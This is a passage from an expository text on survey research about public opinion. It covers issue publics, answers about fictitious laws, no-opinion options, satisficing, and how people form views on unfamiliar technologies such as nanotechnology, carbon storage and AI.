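Converse tested these predictions on eight issues in the panel of 1956 to 1960. The smallest issue public, on power and housing, contained less than 20 percent of the electorate, and none contained a clear majority. Most memberships were scattered, with somewhat more overlap between issues on related subjects. If one informed group had held all the firm opinions, the publics would have been nested, with almost everyone in a public of 20 percent also belonging to a related one of 40 percent.

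Memberships weren't completely independent, however. More than five times as many people belonged to all eight publics as chance would produce, and the same was true of people who belonged to none. If each public had contained 30 percent of people, chance alone would have put about one person in 15,000 in all eight and 5.8 percent in none. Five times those figures is about one in 3,000 and 29 percent. The true overlap may also have been larger than Converse's figures suggest, because some people who answer at random will give the same answer three times in a row, and counting them as members would make the overlap look more random than it is.

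Converse also found that among people who belonged to two issue publics, answers on those issues were correlated much more strongly than in the general public, and almost as strongly as among politicians. This suggests that people who care about two subjects see how they relate. But selecting people with steady answers also removes much of the random error, which would strengthen the correlations anyway.

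Freeder and colleagues' results partly support both views. Well-informed people had more stable scores on long economic scales, as Almond's view predicts. But how stable each person's opinions were also varied by issue, depending on whether they knew the parties' positions on it, which the idea of a single informed group can't explain.

### Ten issues with small publics

Suppose a city faces ten issues, and on each one 15 percent of residents hold a firm opinion while the rest answer surveys by tossing a coin. Half of that 85 percent will change sides between two waves, so response instability on each issue will be 42.5 percent. If the council surveys a different sample on each issue, it will correctly conclude each time that most people have no firm opinion on that issue. But it can't tell from these surveys how many people have no firm opinion on any of the ten.

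If there are ten issues and 15 percent of people hold a firm opinion on each, the share who are firm on at least one depends on how much these issue publics overlap. If membership in one public is unrelated to membership in the others, about 20 percent of people (0.85 to the tenth power) belong to none. The other 80 percent are firm on at least one issue: 35 percent on exactly one, 28 percent on two and 18 percent on three or more. If the same people make up all ten publics, only 15 percent are firm on anything, and they are firm on all ten issues. The average is 1.5 firm opinions per person in either case.

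Converse's results suggest something in between. Suppose a fifth of the city follows politics closely, and each of these people has a 55 percent chance of holding a firm opinion on any given issue, while everyone else has a 5 percent chance. Each issue public still contains 15 percent of the city (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.05), and 52 percent of the city holds a firm opinion on at least one issue.

Freeder and colleagues estimate that 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views, but the others may still have some, because the estimate wouldn't count someone whose only firm opinion is about a local school. On the other hand, adding issues can easily make the public look opinionated. With thirty unrelated issue publics of 15 percent each instead of ten, 99 percent of people would have a firm opinion on at least one issue, though the average person would still lack one on more than 25 of the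 thirty.

### How small the publics are

*Government policy and citizen passion* (Krosnick, 1990) describes a programme of research on how Americans treat the policy issues they care about. People thought more often about attitudes that were important to them, saw rival candidates as further apart on those issues, and used the issues to choose between candidates. These attitudes also resisted change and lasted longer. Krosnick concluded that the American public consists of many small issue publics and that most people belong to very few. Luttrell and Togans later found that importance didn't consistently predict stable answers, so the link between importance and stability is less certain than it seemed in 1990.

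People can be swayed even on issues that matter to them. According to *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?*, Republicans who cared a great deal about an issue resisted following Donald Trump when he took a liberal position on it, but followed him more readily than other Republicans did when he took a conservative one. Members of an issue public may therefore hold firm views on the direction of policy but still follow a leader on how far it should go.

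Anand and Krosnick tested for both an attentive public and issue publics in a study of the 2000 presidential election. They asked about broad foreign policy goals, such as stopping terrorist groups from harming Americans, because someone who opposes a tactic may still support its goal. They used general political knowledge to identify the attentive public and ratings of personal importance to identify each goal's issue public. People's views on these goals were related to which candidate they preferred. The relationship was stronger in the attentive public, in the issue publics, and when the candidates took clear and distinct positions. The two kinds of public can therefore exist side by side. But some people may have adopted the goals of a candidate they already preferred, rather than preferring the candidate because of those goals.

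The political scientist Vincent Hutchings argued in 2003 that people who pay little attention to politics in general still notice when politicians act on matters that concern them. This would help small groups hold politicians to account. Such attention doesn't show that the groups' members have stable opinions, since a driver could notice every vote on road charges and still be torn about them.

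In *Issue Publics*, Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) developed a new way to identify these groups and concluded that they exist but are smaller and more specialised than scholars had assumed. They argue that researchers therefore underestimate how much opinions on issues matter in elections. Small groups are easy to miss in a standard poll. If 2 percent of the public cares intensely about one bus route, a poll of 1,000 people will include about 20 of them. If all 20 want to keep the route and everyone else is evenly split, the poll will show 51 percent support. Pollsters could analyse the 20 separately, but the margin of error would be about 22 points. Most pollsters would also ask only about public transport in general, or not ask about it at all.

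City politics seems to have publics of this size. *Municipal Issue Publics*, by Vanhooren, Lucas and Breux, uses a nationally representative 2025 survey of more than 6,000 Canadians, with 1,300 answers in people's own words. Forty-five percent named a municipal issue they cared deeply about, and the researchers identified 32 issue publics, on subjects including housing, policing, public transit and snow removal. If the 45 percent were spread evenly, each public would contain about 1.4 percent of the population. Membership varied with age, home ownership and ideology, and members often wanted different policies from the wider public. A council that followed the general public on snow removal might disappoint the people who care most about it. But one survey can't show whether those people would want the same policy a few months later.

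### Stated importance and votes

If issue publics influence elections, voters should give more weight to the issues they call important. In *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation*, Krosnick (1988) acknowledged that earlier studies had found little support for this idea and retested it with methods he considered more suitable. His results were mixed. *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, by Leeper and Robison, reports that importance significantly strengthened the link between issues and votes in eight of his thirteen tests, but in only two after he controlled for party and ideology.

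Leeper and Robison then ran 48 tests on American presidential election surveys from 1980 to 2008. For each issue, they calculated whether a person stood closer to the Republican or the Democratic candidate, and checked whether this predicted votes better among people who rated the issue as important. They controlled for party, ideology, views of the economy and personal characteristics. The difference went in the expected direction in 36 tests but was statistically significant in only eight. If importance had no effect, about 24 tests would have gone in the expected direction, and two or three would have been significant by chance. On average, being closer to a candidate made about 5 points more difference to the vote among people who attached above-average importance to the issue. The results suggest that importance has a small effect.

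Voters often adopt their candidate's positions, which makes such surveys hard to interpret. To avoid this problem, Leeper and Robison ran an experiment in December 2016. They asked people what they thought about several issues and how important each issue was. About a week later, 743 of them chose one candidate from each of five pairs of invented candidates. The researchers had randomly assigned each candidate's party, background and positions on five issues.

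Importance made no statistically significant difference on any of the five issues. On taxing the rich, the effect of agreeing with a candidate rose from 9 points among people who attached the least importance to the issue to 25 points among those who attached the most. On sending ground troops to fight the Islamic State, it fell from 28 points to 5. The margins of error on these four figures ranged from 12 to 24 points, so importance could still have a moderate effect on a particular issue, but there was no sign of a consistent effect across issues. People were about 22 points more likely to choose a candidate from their own party than one from the other party.

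These results count against using importance ratings to predict elections, but they provide little evidence about whether the opinions are stable. A shopkeeper may oppose the charge in every survey, call it very important and still vote for the mayor who proposed it, because she trusts him more than his opponent on everything else. The ratings may also pick out the wrong people, in which case the tests could miss real issue publics who do vote on their issues.

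### Finding the members

Researchers have used several methods to decide who belongs to an issue public, and each one finds different people.

| Method | People it finds | Members it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of importance | Anyone who says they care, including those who say so about everything | People who care but give modest ratings |
| Naming the most important issue | People for whom the issue comes to mind first | People who care more about another issue |
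| Group interest | People with something at stake, such as drivers or shopkeepers | People who care as a matter of principle |
| Behaviour | People who write letters, donate or protest | People with firm opinions but little time |
| Repeated answers | People who take the same side in every wave | People who changed their minds for good reasons |

Importance ratings tend to produce large groups. In the 2016 experiment, the average rating for the five issues ranged from 3.0 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, so a researcher who counted everyone at or above the midpoint would find several overlapping majorities. The size of the group also depends on the wording. When the American National Election Studies changed the answer options for some importance questions in 2008, many more people rated the issues as low in importance. Leeper and Robison lowered importance ratings for a trade agreement by adding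 a statement that the agreement was probably not relevant to the respondent, but opinions on the agreement itself didn't differ significantly.

Pollsters can avoid large groups by making people choose among issues. Good Authority's *What voters say is important doesn't actually affect their vote* (2024) describes polls that ask people to rank issues or to name their priorities in their own words. But a question that allows one answer records only each person's top issue. If everyone in the ten-issue city were firm on three issues, the average issue public would contain 30 percent of people, and the question would count only 10 percent. The answers also follow the news. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2020), in *A Choice‐Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, note that people often name issues they have heard a lot about, even if other issues matter more to them personally.

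When people answer open questions, they may not write about what they mainly care about. Hobbs and Green (2025) argue in *Categorizing Topics Versus Inferring Attitudes* that people answer with narrow statements that stand in for more general attitudes. A man who writes "potholes" may mainly be angry about how the council spends its money. A researcher who sorted answers by topic would put him in the issue public for road repairs, even though his opinions on road repairs might be weak.

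Hanretty and colleagues instead estimate an issue's importance from people's choices, by measuring how much less they support a candidate who disagrees with them on it. They applied the method to 34 issues in Britain and found that the most important ones divided social liberals from social conservatives, rather than the economic left from the right. Their measure describes the electorate as a whole, so it doesn't identify which people care about an issue.

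Researchers can also look for people whom an issue affects. In *Still Not Important Enough*, a study of the 2020 American election, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) separately examined people more deeply affected by the coronavirus, as well as using what people said was important. Looking at who is affected avoids the problems with ratings, but these people may not have firm opinions. A nurse who worked through the pandemic might have been more torn about school closures than someone who stayed at home.

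### Letting people choose the issue

Most surveys ask everyone about the same issues, so a person's firmest opinions may never come up. To get around this, the political scientists Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu asked respondents to describe an issue that mattered to them in their own words, and a language model wrote material about it during the survey. They used this method to study how people react to arguments against their deeply held views. Testing whether people give more stable answers on issues they have chosen requires asking them again weeks or months later.

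To see what such a survey might find in the ten-issue city, suppose that everyone with a firm opinion chooses an issue on which they hold one, and that everyone else chooses at random.

| Overlap between the ten publics | Firm on at least one issue | Change sides on an assigned issue | Change sides on the chosen issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memberships unrelated | 80% | 42.5% | 10% |
| One fifth of people much more likely to be firm | 52% | 42.5% | 24% |
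| The same people in all ten | 15% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

Instability on an assigned issue is the same in all three cities. The cities differ only when people choose the issue themselves, and the size of the resulting drop in instability shows how many people hold a firm opinion on something. In a real survey the drop would probably be smaller, since some people would name whatever was in the news.

To test whether an opinion lasts, researchers would have to repeat the question the model wrote in the first wave, even if the person now names another issue. If Anna chose traffic in March and schools in June, asking her only about schools in June would not show whether her opinion on traffic had lasted.

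The model could also make answers look stable by writing questions that almost everyone answers the same way. Suppose Anna writes that she worries about traffic, and the model writes a question about whether streets should be safe for children. She will say yes in March and again in June, as would nearly anyone else. To check for this, researchers could put each question to a second person who had chosen a different issue. If that person's answers were as stable as Anna's, the stability would come from the question and not from her interest in traffic.

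## Answers about fictitious issues and the "don't know" option

Nobody can have a stored opinion on a law that doesn't exist, so asking about an invented law shows how many people will answer without one. Researchers call such answers pseudo-opinions. The term also covers opinions people give on real subjects they have never heard of.

In 1947, the American market researcher Sam Gill reported that 70 percent of people had given an opinion on the "Metallic Metals Act", which he had made up. One of the four answers offered was that the act would be good but should be left to individual states. Gill didn't report how many people he had asked or how hard the interviewers had pressed them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later looked for records of the study, found none, and treated the 70 percent figure as an anecdote. Better-documented surveys have produced much lower figures.

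### Inventing a law

In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues published a survey that asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. Smith reports that 33 percent took a side. Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real bills, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, which were so obscure that hardly anyone could have known them. Between 26 and 31 percent gave an opinion. Smith's *Educated Don't Knows* reproduces another version, in which interviewers said that Congress "has been considering the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978" and asked whether people favoured or opposed it, adding "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?"

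Sturgis and Smith (2010; a different Smith) extended this research to Britain in *Fictitious issues revisited*, using two fictitious bills. In August 2006, interviewers visited about ten people in each of 210 constituencies. They told half of them that "Parliament is currently considering The Monetary Control Bill" and asked how far they supported or opposed it, on a five-point scale. They asked the other half the same question about an Agricultural Trade Bill.

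The polling company YouGov has since repeated the Cincinnati question online. In a survey for HuffPost during Barack Obama's presidency, the question began "some people say the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed" and offered "unsure" as an answer.

| Subject | Sample | Gave an opinion | Gave an opinion when offered "no opinion" or "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Affairs Act | Cincinnati area | 33% | About 10% |
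| Agricultural Trade and Monetary Control Acts | United States | 26–31% | About 10% |
| Agricultural Trade Bill | Britain | 11% | |
| Monetary Control Bill | Britain | 15% | |
| Public Affairs Act | 334 Americans, online | | 15% |

The British figures are low partly because they leave out people who chose "neither support nor oppose", between a fifth and a quarter of the sample. Sturgis and Smith suspect that many of these people used the middle answer to avoid admitting ignorance. Counting them would bring the British total to about a third, close to the American results. When YouGov asked British people about the Public Affairs Act, 18 percent gave an opinion, according to Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*

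### Who answers

On real issues, Americans who didn't finish high school are typically two to three times as likely as college-educated people to give no opinion. On the invented and obscure laws, the less educated were more likely to give an opinion. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, found the same pattern with three invented issues, and also that Black respondents gave opinions more often. Bishop and his colleagues had earlier speculated that Black respondents might not want to admit ignorance to a white interviewer. When the question offered a no-opinion option, the education gap shrank to less than two percentage points on each law Smith compares. This suggests that less educated people felt more pressure to answer, not that they were more inclined to form opinions.

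In Britain, neither education nor age affected whether people gave an opinion on either bill. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give one, while those who did better on a short political quiz were less likely to, even though interest and knowledge usually go together. Sturgis and Smith explain that people who see themselves as politically engaged feel they ought to have a view. They tested this by asking some people about their interest before the question on the bill and others after it. For the Agricultural Trade Bill, interest had a larger effect when people were asked about it first. The difference was in the same direction for the other bill but wasn't statistically significant.

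A more recent British study by Roosmarijn de Geus and Jane Green fits this explanation, although it measured recognition rather than opinion. UnHerd reports that 37 percent of people claimed to have heard of an invented "Remain Party", while 19 percent claimed to have heard of the real Women's Equality Party. Among people who knew little about politics, those who paid it the most attention were more likely to claim they had heard of a fictitious party.

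### Guesses and inferences

People who answer such questions may be guessing, perhaps to please the interviewer or hide their ignorance. They may also reasonably infer an answer from the name of the law or from how far they trust the government. In an example from Smith, a person favours measures against inflation, assumes from the Monetary Control Act's name that it is such a measure, and therefore supports it. The act actually dealt with bank regulation, so she reasoned soundly from a false belief.

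| | If people guess at random | If people infer a meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Link with other opinions | None | Answers follow party, trust in government or views on the economy |
| Naming a politician who supports the law | Doesn't change which side people take | Moves people towards their own party's side |
| Asking again later | Second answer is unrelated to the first | People tend to repeat their answer |

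In Britain, supporters of the Monetary Control Bill outnumbered opponents by two to one, while opinion on the Agricultural Trade Bill was evenly split. The lopsided result on the first bill doesn't rule out guessing, because Converse allowed that guesses might lean towards one side. Some people might favour whatever an interviewer mentions, but a general habit of saying yes would have produced a majority for both bills.

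The link with other opinions is better evidence. Schuman and Presser found that answers on the obscure laws correlated with confidence in the government, and people's asides showed they thought they were discussing something real. In Britain, Labour supporters were significantly more likely than others to support the Agricultural Trade Bill. Sturgis and Smith suggest that people took it to be about aid and debt relief for poor countries, which was in the news at the time. This is a guess, since they didn't ask what people thought the bill would do.

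YouGov also told some people who supported repealing the Public Affairs Act. When Americans heard that President Obama did, 39 percent of Republicans disagreed with repeal, compared with 3 percent of Democrats. When they heard that Republicans in Congress did, 28 percent of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4 percent of Republicans. In Britain, Jones gives these figures for Labour voters, though the groups were small:

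| What Labour voters heard | Support repeal | Oppose repeal |
|---|---|---|
| No party mentioned | 12% | 11% |
| Some Conservative politicians want repeal | 10% | 24% |
| Some Labour politicians want repeal | 19% | 4% |

These experiments show that people use a hint when given one, but not that they would find one on their own. When HuffPost mentioned no politician, the difference between the parties was slight and not statistically significant. When it then asked people what the act was about, 64 percent were unsure, and only 17 percent chose one of the three meanings offered.

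Bishop and colleagues concluded that people give these opinions largely because of pressure from how the question is put and how interviewers handle "don't know" answers. This is compatible with inference, because people can feel pressed to answer and then choose a side by inferring what the question means. The pressure doesn't seem to work only on people who hate to admit ignorance. Bishop and colleagues found little or no relationship between willingness to admit ignorance and the tendency to answer, although they measured that willingness with as few as one question. Some people probably guess at random, and answers would still correlate with party or trust if other people inferred a meaning.

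### What a pseudo-opinion can reveal

An answer about an invented law can reveal something about a person without being an opinion on that law. Suppose a city council asks residents about a fictitious "Central Streets Order". Half of the residents trust the council and half don't, and a quarter of each group takes a side. Among those who take a side, 90 percent of the residents who trust the council support the order, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. If Anna supports the order, the chance that she trusts the council rises from 50 to 90 percent, but the council has learned nothing about what she wants for the city's streets.

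Her answer might also be quite stable. If people answered independently each time with these odds, only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent would change sides in a second wave, fewer than the 23 percent average in Jenke and King's surveys. Smith also expects answers about fictitious laws to show some consistency over time. Stable answers that fit a person's other views are therefore not enough to show that she has an opinion on the subject. The council could test whether people are reacting to the order's name by changing the name and seeing whether support changes sharply.

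With real issues, it is harder to say how much someone must know before their answer counts as an opinion. In a 1956 study in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, between 14 and 47 percent of people who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. Smith discusses a believer in free markets who opposes raising the minimum wage without knowing how much it is. He has an opinion on the minimum wage because he objects to having one at all. But suppose he doesn't know what "minimum wage" means and opposes the increase only because he has heard that the minimum wage is a socialist programme. Smith thinks it may then be fairer to say that his attitude is towards government, not the minimum wage.

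### No-opinion options and filters

Researchers can let people decline to answer in two main ways. They can include a no-opinion option, such as "unsure", among the answers to a question. Or they can use a filter, which is a separate question about whether the person has an opinion, and then ask the main question only of those who say yes.

Explicitly offering people a way to say they have no opinion can greatly change the results. In one of the Cincinnati experiments, offering the answer "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share of people who gave an opinion on the fictitious Public Affairs Act from 24 to 4 percent. On real issues, Schuman and Presser found that an explicit "don't know" option typically raised the share choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment in the General Social Survey, 4.7 percent of people didn't place themselves on a scale from liberal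 to conservative when the question didn't mention "don't know". When it did, 22.4 percent chose that answer.

"Don't know" is always a correct answer to a question about an invented law, but on a real issue some of the people who choose it may be torn. Interviewers in a national survey on wind energy classed 45 percent of "don't know" answers as ambivalent. In the University of Michigan's 1956 election survey, an average of 34 percent of people who took no side on an issue chose "not sure, it depends", while 60 percent said they had no opinion. A study of Taiwanese women's answers to six questions about abortion attributed 76 percent of "don't know" answers to ambivalence. Other people may say "don't know" because they are shy, value their privacy, want to finish sooner or need a moment to think.

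In the Michigan panel that Converse used, less educated people were more than three times as likely as the better educated to say they had no opinion, but slightly less likely to say "it depends". On a General Social Survey question about how harshly courts treat criminals, 7.1 percent gave no answer, and these people tended to give liberal answers to several other questions. Smith suspects they were torn between their liberal inclinations and their worry about crime. If researchers excluded them as people without opinions, they would lose a group with a recognisable outlook.

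### Satisficing

Jon Krosnick developed the idea that survey respondents satisfice, meaning that they settle for a passable answer. He expects them to do this more when a question is hard or when they have little skill or motivation for answering it. Someone who is satisficing may choose "no opinion" if the survey offers it, even though a few seconds' thought would have told her which side she favoured. She may pick the first reasonable answer if "no opinion" isn't offered.

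In 2002, Krosnick and colleagues examined no-opinion options using nine experiments in three household surveys. People chose the option more often if they had less education, put little effort into answering, or answered secretly instead of aloud. They also chose it more often on questions later in the interview. Leaving the option out didn't make answers less consistent over time or less responsive to a change in the question. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that surveys offering the option may miss real opinions without getting better data.

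The education result is ambiguous because less educated people may have fewer opinions on some subjects. The result for later questions fits satisficing better, since people get tired during an interview but don't lose their opinions.

An example shows why consistency matters. Suppose 1,000 people answer a two-sided question that has no no-opinion option. Of these, 700 have opinions and change sides one time in ten, while the other 300 pick a side at random each time. Between two waves, 70 + 150 = 220 people (22 percent) change sides. Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 would choose a no-opinion option if it were offered.

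| Who chooses "no opinion" | People left who change sides | Response instability |
|---|---|---|
| 200 coin-tossers | 70 + 50 = 120 of 800 | 15% |
| 140 people with opinions and 60 coin-tossers | 56 + 120 = 176 of 800 | 22% |

If the "don't know" option removed only nonattitudes, the remaining answers should be clearly more stable. Krosnick and colleagues' results look more like the second row, in which most of the people who chose the option had opinions. But their experiments asked about real issues, and the option probably works much better for subjects that almost nobody has heard of.

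### When to let people decline

A filter is most useful when a subject is unfamiliar, as with many questions on carbon storage, or when an interviewer's presence makes it embarrassing to admit ignorance. Even then, it will miss some nonattitudes. The Michigan interviewers asked people whether they had an opinion on power and housing before asking what it was, but Converse's model still classed more than half of those who took a side in every wave as having no opinion. Asking whether people have heard of a subject can also fail, since many people claimed to know the Remain Party.

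A filter does more harm when people know the subject but hesitate. The father torn between cleaner air and driving to work may say he has no opinion on the charge, although he would vote for it if he had to choose. The council could offer "no opinion" and then ask those who choose it which way they lean, if either. It should report these leanings separately and ask the same people again a few months later. If most of them keep the same leaning, the filter without the follow-up question would have hidden real preferences.

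Some people would still invent a leaning because the council pressed them. To see how common this is, the council could ask a random part of the sample about the fictitious Central Streets Order in the same way. It would also have to decide what to tell these respondents afterwards. In the British study, interviewers told people who had said "don't know" that the bill didn't exist, but said nothing to those who had given an opinion, to spare them embarrassment.

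## Opinions about unfamiliar new technologies

A survey about a new technology can resemble one about a fictitious law, because many people first hear of the subject when they read the question. In the 2000s, this was true of nanotechnology, which makes materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. It was also true of carbon capture and storage, which traps the carbon dioxide from burning fuel and keeps it underground. But these technologies exist, so people can learn about them, and researchers can study how learning affects their opinions.

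### Judging a technology without knowing much about it

The communication researcher Dietram Scheufele conducted one of the first national surveys on nanotechnology, according to UW–Madison's *Study examines public attitudes on nanotechnology*. He and Bruce Lewenstein found that Americans formed opinions about the technology without the relevant scientific information, using mental shortcuts that often came from the mass media. In an essay, Scheufele compares this to deciding whether to fly. Passengers don't study aviation safety, but many trust regulators to make air travel safer, and some choose a large airline over a small, cheap one. He thinks it makes sense for people to treat new technologies the same way.

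One shortcut people use to form an opinion about a new technology is to compare it with something familiar. According to a report on nanotechnology from the Pew Charitable Trusts, people who lacked balanced information often compared it to asbestos, dioxin, Agent Orange or nuclear power, and many of these comparisons could be misleading. Someone who thinks of asbestos may worry about breathing in tiny particles, while someone who thinks of computer chips may expect better phones.

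People can also judge unfamiliar technologies by their general values. Ho, Scheufele and Corley (2010) surveyed 1,015 American adults for *Making sense of policy choices* and found that highly religious people were less supportive of federal funding for nanotechnology than less religious people.

Others judge a new technology by whether they trust those in charge of it. Chen and Wen linked trust in AI to attitudes towards governments and corporations, in a study reviewed in *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026). But Molina and Sundar found that people who distrust other humans may, under some conditions, trust AI more.

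Finally, people may answer from feeling. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues found in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that people who knew little about nanotechnology readily judged whether its risks outweighed its benefits, and that their first reactions were largely emotional. But feelings are hard to separate from opinions. Someone who says that nanotechnology makes her uneasy and then that it is too risky may be giving the same evaluation twice.

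Suppose the council wants to enforce its charge with cameras that use AI to recognise cars. Anna has never heard of them, but she might base an answer on a comparison with speed cameras, concern for her privacy, distrust of the supplier or a feeling of unease. Her answer could be stable even if she knew nothing about the cameras, as long as she reacted the same way each time she was asked.

### Grading technologies people had never heard of

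Daamen, de Best-Waldhober and colleagues (2009), in *Pseudo-opinions on CCS technologies*, tested how stable people's opinions are about an unfamiliar technology, carbon capture and storage (CCS). In December 2004, they asked 327 people in the Netherlands about six ways of producing energy with CCS, giving only a short name for each, such as "retrieval of methane gas by storing captured CO2 in coal beds". About three quarters of the sample had no idea what capturing and storing carbon dioxide meant, and 38 percent couldn't identify carbon dioxide as a greenhouse gas.

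Depending on the option, between 65 and 91 percent of people said they had never heard of it. In the next question, they could grade the option from 1 to 10, as in Dutch schools, where a 6 is just enough to pass, or answer "no opinion". Only 26 to 36 percent chose "no opinion". Between 40 and 56 percent of the whole sample graded an option immediately after saying they had never heard of it. For the coal-bed option, 183 of the 299 people who hadn't heard of it gave it a grade.

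People graded the same options again about twelve minutes later. The correlations between their first and second grades ranged from 0.32 to 0.48. At the typical value of about 0.35, the first grades predict only 12 percent of the variation in the second.

These figures don't measure instability alone, because people received new information before they graded the options again. They read a short text about global warming and learned from it that each option could cut Dutch carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2030. The second set of questions also included two extra sentences about each option. Average grades rose significantly for five of the six options, so some people may have had a reason to change their grade. The correlations may also be low partly because most people gave similar grades.

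To find out whether the information caused the changes, the researchers ran a second survey of 300 people in November 2005. This time, people did an unrelated and slightly annoying task between the two sets of grades. The average grade fell for four options, by 0.04 to 0.16 points. Daamen and colleagues suggest that the task put people in a bad mood. That would mean people were answering from feeling, but the falls were tiny, and people might also have become stricter or more bored by the second round. A comparison group with a pleasant task would have tested this explanation better.

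### The Information-Choice Questionnaire

The alternative was to inform people before asking for their opinions. Dutch researchers developed the Information-Choice Questionnaire in the 1980s to study preferences about electricity generation. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen (2006), in *Public perceptions and preferences regarding large scale implementation of six CO2 capture*, describe how they adapted it to carbon storage.

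The researchers first worked with experts to define the problem as how best to cut Dutch carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2030. They interviewed 14 experts from government, industry, research institutes and an environmental group about the consequences of each option, and seven experts checked the results. Psychologists rewrote the material in plain language, and another group of experts reviewed it for accuracy and balance. The researchers then tested the questionnaire on 23 teenagers with a low level of education and on 100 ordinary citizens.

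In the final version, 995 people read a description of each option and 8 to 12 of its aspects and consequences, such as its price, its safety and the new pipelines it would need. They rated each aspect or consequence from −9 (a very big disadvantage) to +9 (a very big advantage). They then graded each option as a whole, chose the one they preferred, and named any they found unacceptable. Rating the consequences separately was meant to help people use the information they had read.

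The table compares their grades with those of the 327 people in the first survey.

| Option | Had never heard of it | First grade | Grade 12 minutes later | Correlation between the two | Grade from informed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from coal | 68% | 5.72 | 6.22 | 0.36 | 6.23 |
| Electricity from natural gas, using fuel cells | 65% | 6.08 | 6.38 | 0.35 | 6.51 |
| Hydrogen from coal | 82% | 5.83 | 6.37 | 0.48 | 6.27 |
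| Hydrogen from natural gas, in large plants | 71% | 6.23 | 6.50 | 0.34 | 6.35 |
| Methane from coal beds | 91% | 5.61 | 6.45 | 0.39 | 5.94 |
| Hydrogen from natural gas, for vehicles | 72% | 6.11 | 6.22 | 0.32 | 6.46 |

The informed sample gave higher grades than the uninformed sample had at first, but by at most half a point. Only 1 to 6 percent found any given option unacceptable. *Informed and uninformed public opinions on CO2-capture and storage technologies* (2009) describes the result as reluctant agreement.

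De Best-Waldhober and Daamen call the uninformed opinions "totally worthless" for predicting future ones, which is fair for individuals, but the averages were more informative. Both samples preferred the three options using natural gas to the two using coal, and put the coal-bed option last. The uninformed sample may have inferred this from the options' names, which mentioned coal or gas. Respondents in 2005 ranked the three groups in the same order, and their average first grades were all within 0.15 points of those from 2004. However, a short, encouraging text raised the coal-bed option from last place to second.

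Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the differences in stability between the options either. The highest correlations were for the two options that the fewest people had heard of. With only six options this may be a coincidence, or some people may have had firm views on coal and applied them to any option that mentioned it.

The informed grades depended only partly on the information. For five of the six options, people's ratings of the consequences, taken together, correlated at more than 0.5 with their overall grade. But some serious drawbacks seemed to make no difference. People rated accidents and deaths in coal mines at −5.4 on average, yet those who rated them worst graded coal-fired electricity no lower than others. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen conclude that people recognised the drawback without considering it an important argument. They also suggest that the information may have left out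 things that mattered to people, or that some people hadn't made up their minds.

About three quarters of the informed sample said that their opinion of carbon storage had changed substantially or a great deal. Researchers would have to ask the same people again weeks later, without repeating the information, to find out whether their new opinions lasted. The questionnaire also offered no alternatives to carbon storage, and de Best-Waldhober and Daamen acknowledge that the grades people gave it might change if they could compare it with renewable or nuclear energy. An Information-Choice Questionnaire can be useful to a government planning a public debate because it estimates what people would think after learning about particular options, but it doesn't measure what they think now.

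### Learning more about nanotechnology

Early polls found that the few people who knew about nanotechnology tended to view it most favourably. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) tested the "familiarity hypothesis", the idea that support would therefore grow as more people learned about it. Kahan, Braman and colleagues describe the experiment at greater length in a working paper, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008).

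In December 2006, the researchers surveyed 1,862 Americans online. More than 80 percent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. About 1,500 people read a two-sentence definition before saying whether its benefits outweighed its risks. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its benefits, such as better medical treatments, and one on its risks, such as harm from breathing in particles.

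The researchers had also measured people's values. Hierarchical people are more comfortable with differences in rank and authority than egalitarians are, and individualists put more weight on personal freedom than communitarians do. In the table, 1 means the risks greatly outweigh the benefits and 4 means the benefits greatly outweigh the risks.

| Group | Definition only | Benefits and risks explained |
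|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The information did not change the overall average, but it moved people with different values in opposite directions. Kahan and colleagues call this polarisation, which is a rather strong word because both groups stayed slightly on the favourable side of the 2.5 midpoint. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a difference in the expected direction to count as significant.

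The two groups hardly differed when they read only the definition, so people seem to need some information before they can apply their values to a new technology. Zaller similarly assumed that people need background information to resist an argument. But nobody gave an opinion twice, so the experiment can't show whether people who connected nanotechnology with their values would give more stable answers.

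Research by Kahan and colleagues casts doubt on the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that people will support nanotechnology more as they learn about it. Among people who read only a definition of nanotechnology, 81 percent of those already familiar with it thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and the internet, which learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have caused. Kahan and colleagues think that some people's values, especially individualism, make them both less worried about such risks and more likely to read about new technologies.

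Research on carbon storage suggests the same. In *‘I reject your reality and substitute my own!’*, Brunsting, de Best-Waldhober and Terwel (2013) compared people's attitudes with their scores on a knowledge test and concluded that knowing more hardly improves attitudes. Supporters of a new technology therefore can't assume that people with no opinion will support it once they understand it.

### Opinion on AI in 2026

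AI is far more familiar to the public than carbon storage was in 2004. In a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, Flanders and Nungsari analysed provisional World Values Survey data from interviews starting in 2024 or 2025. Interviewers asked 40,960 people in 24 countries whether AI was good or bad for humanity. The percentages below are simple shares of everyone interviewed.

| Answer | People | Share |
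|---|---|---|
| Good | 19,389 | 47% |
| Bad | 14,414 | 35% |
| Had not heard of AI | 4,730 | 12% |
| Don't know | 1,963 | 5% |
| No answer, or not asked | 464 | 1% |

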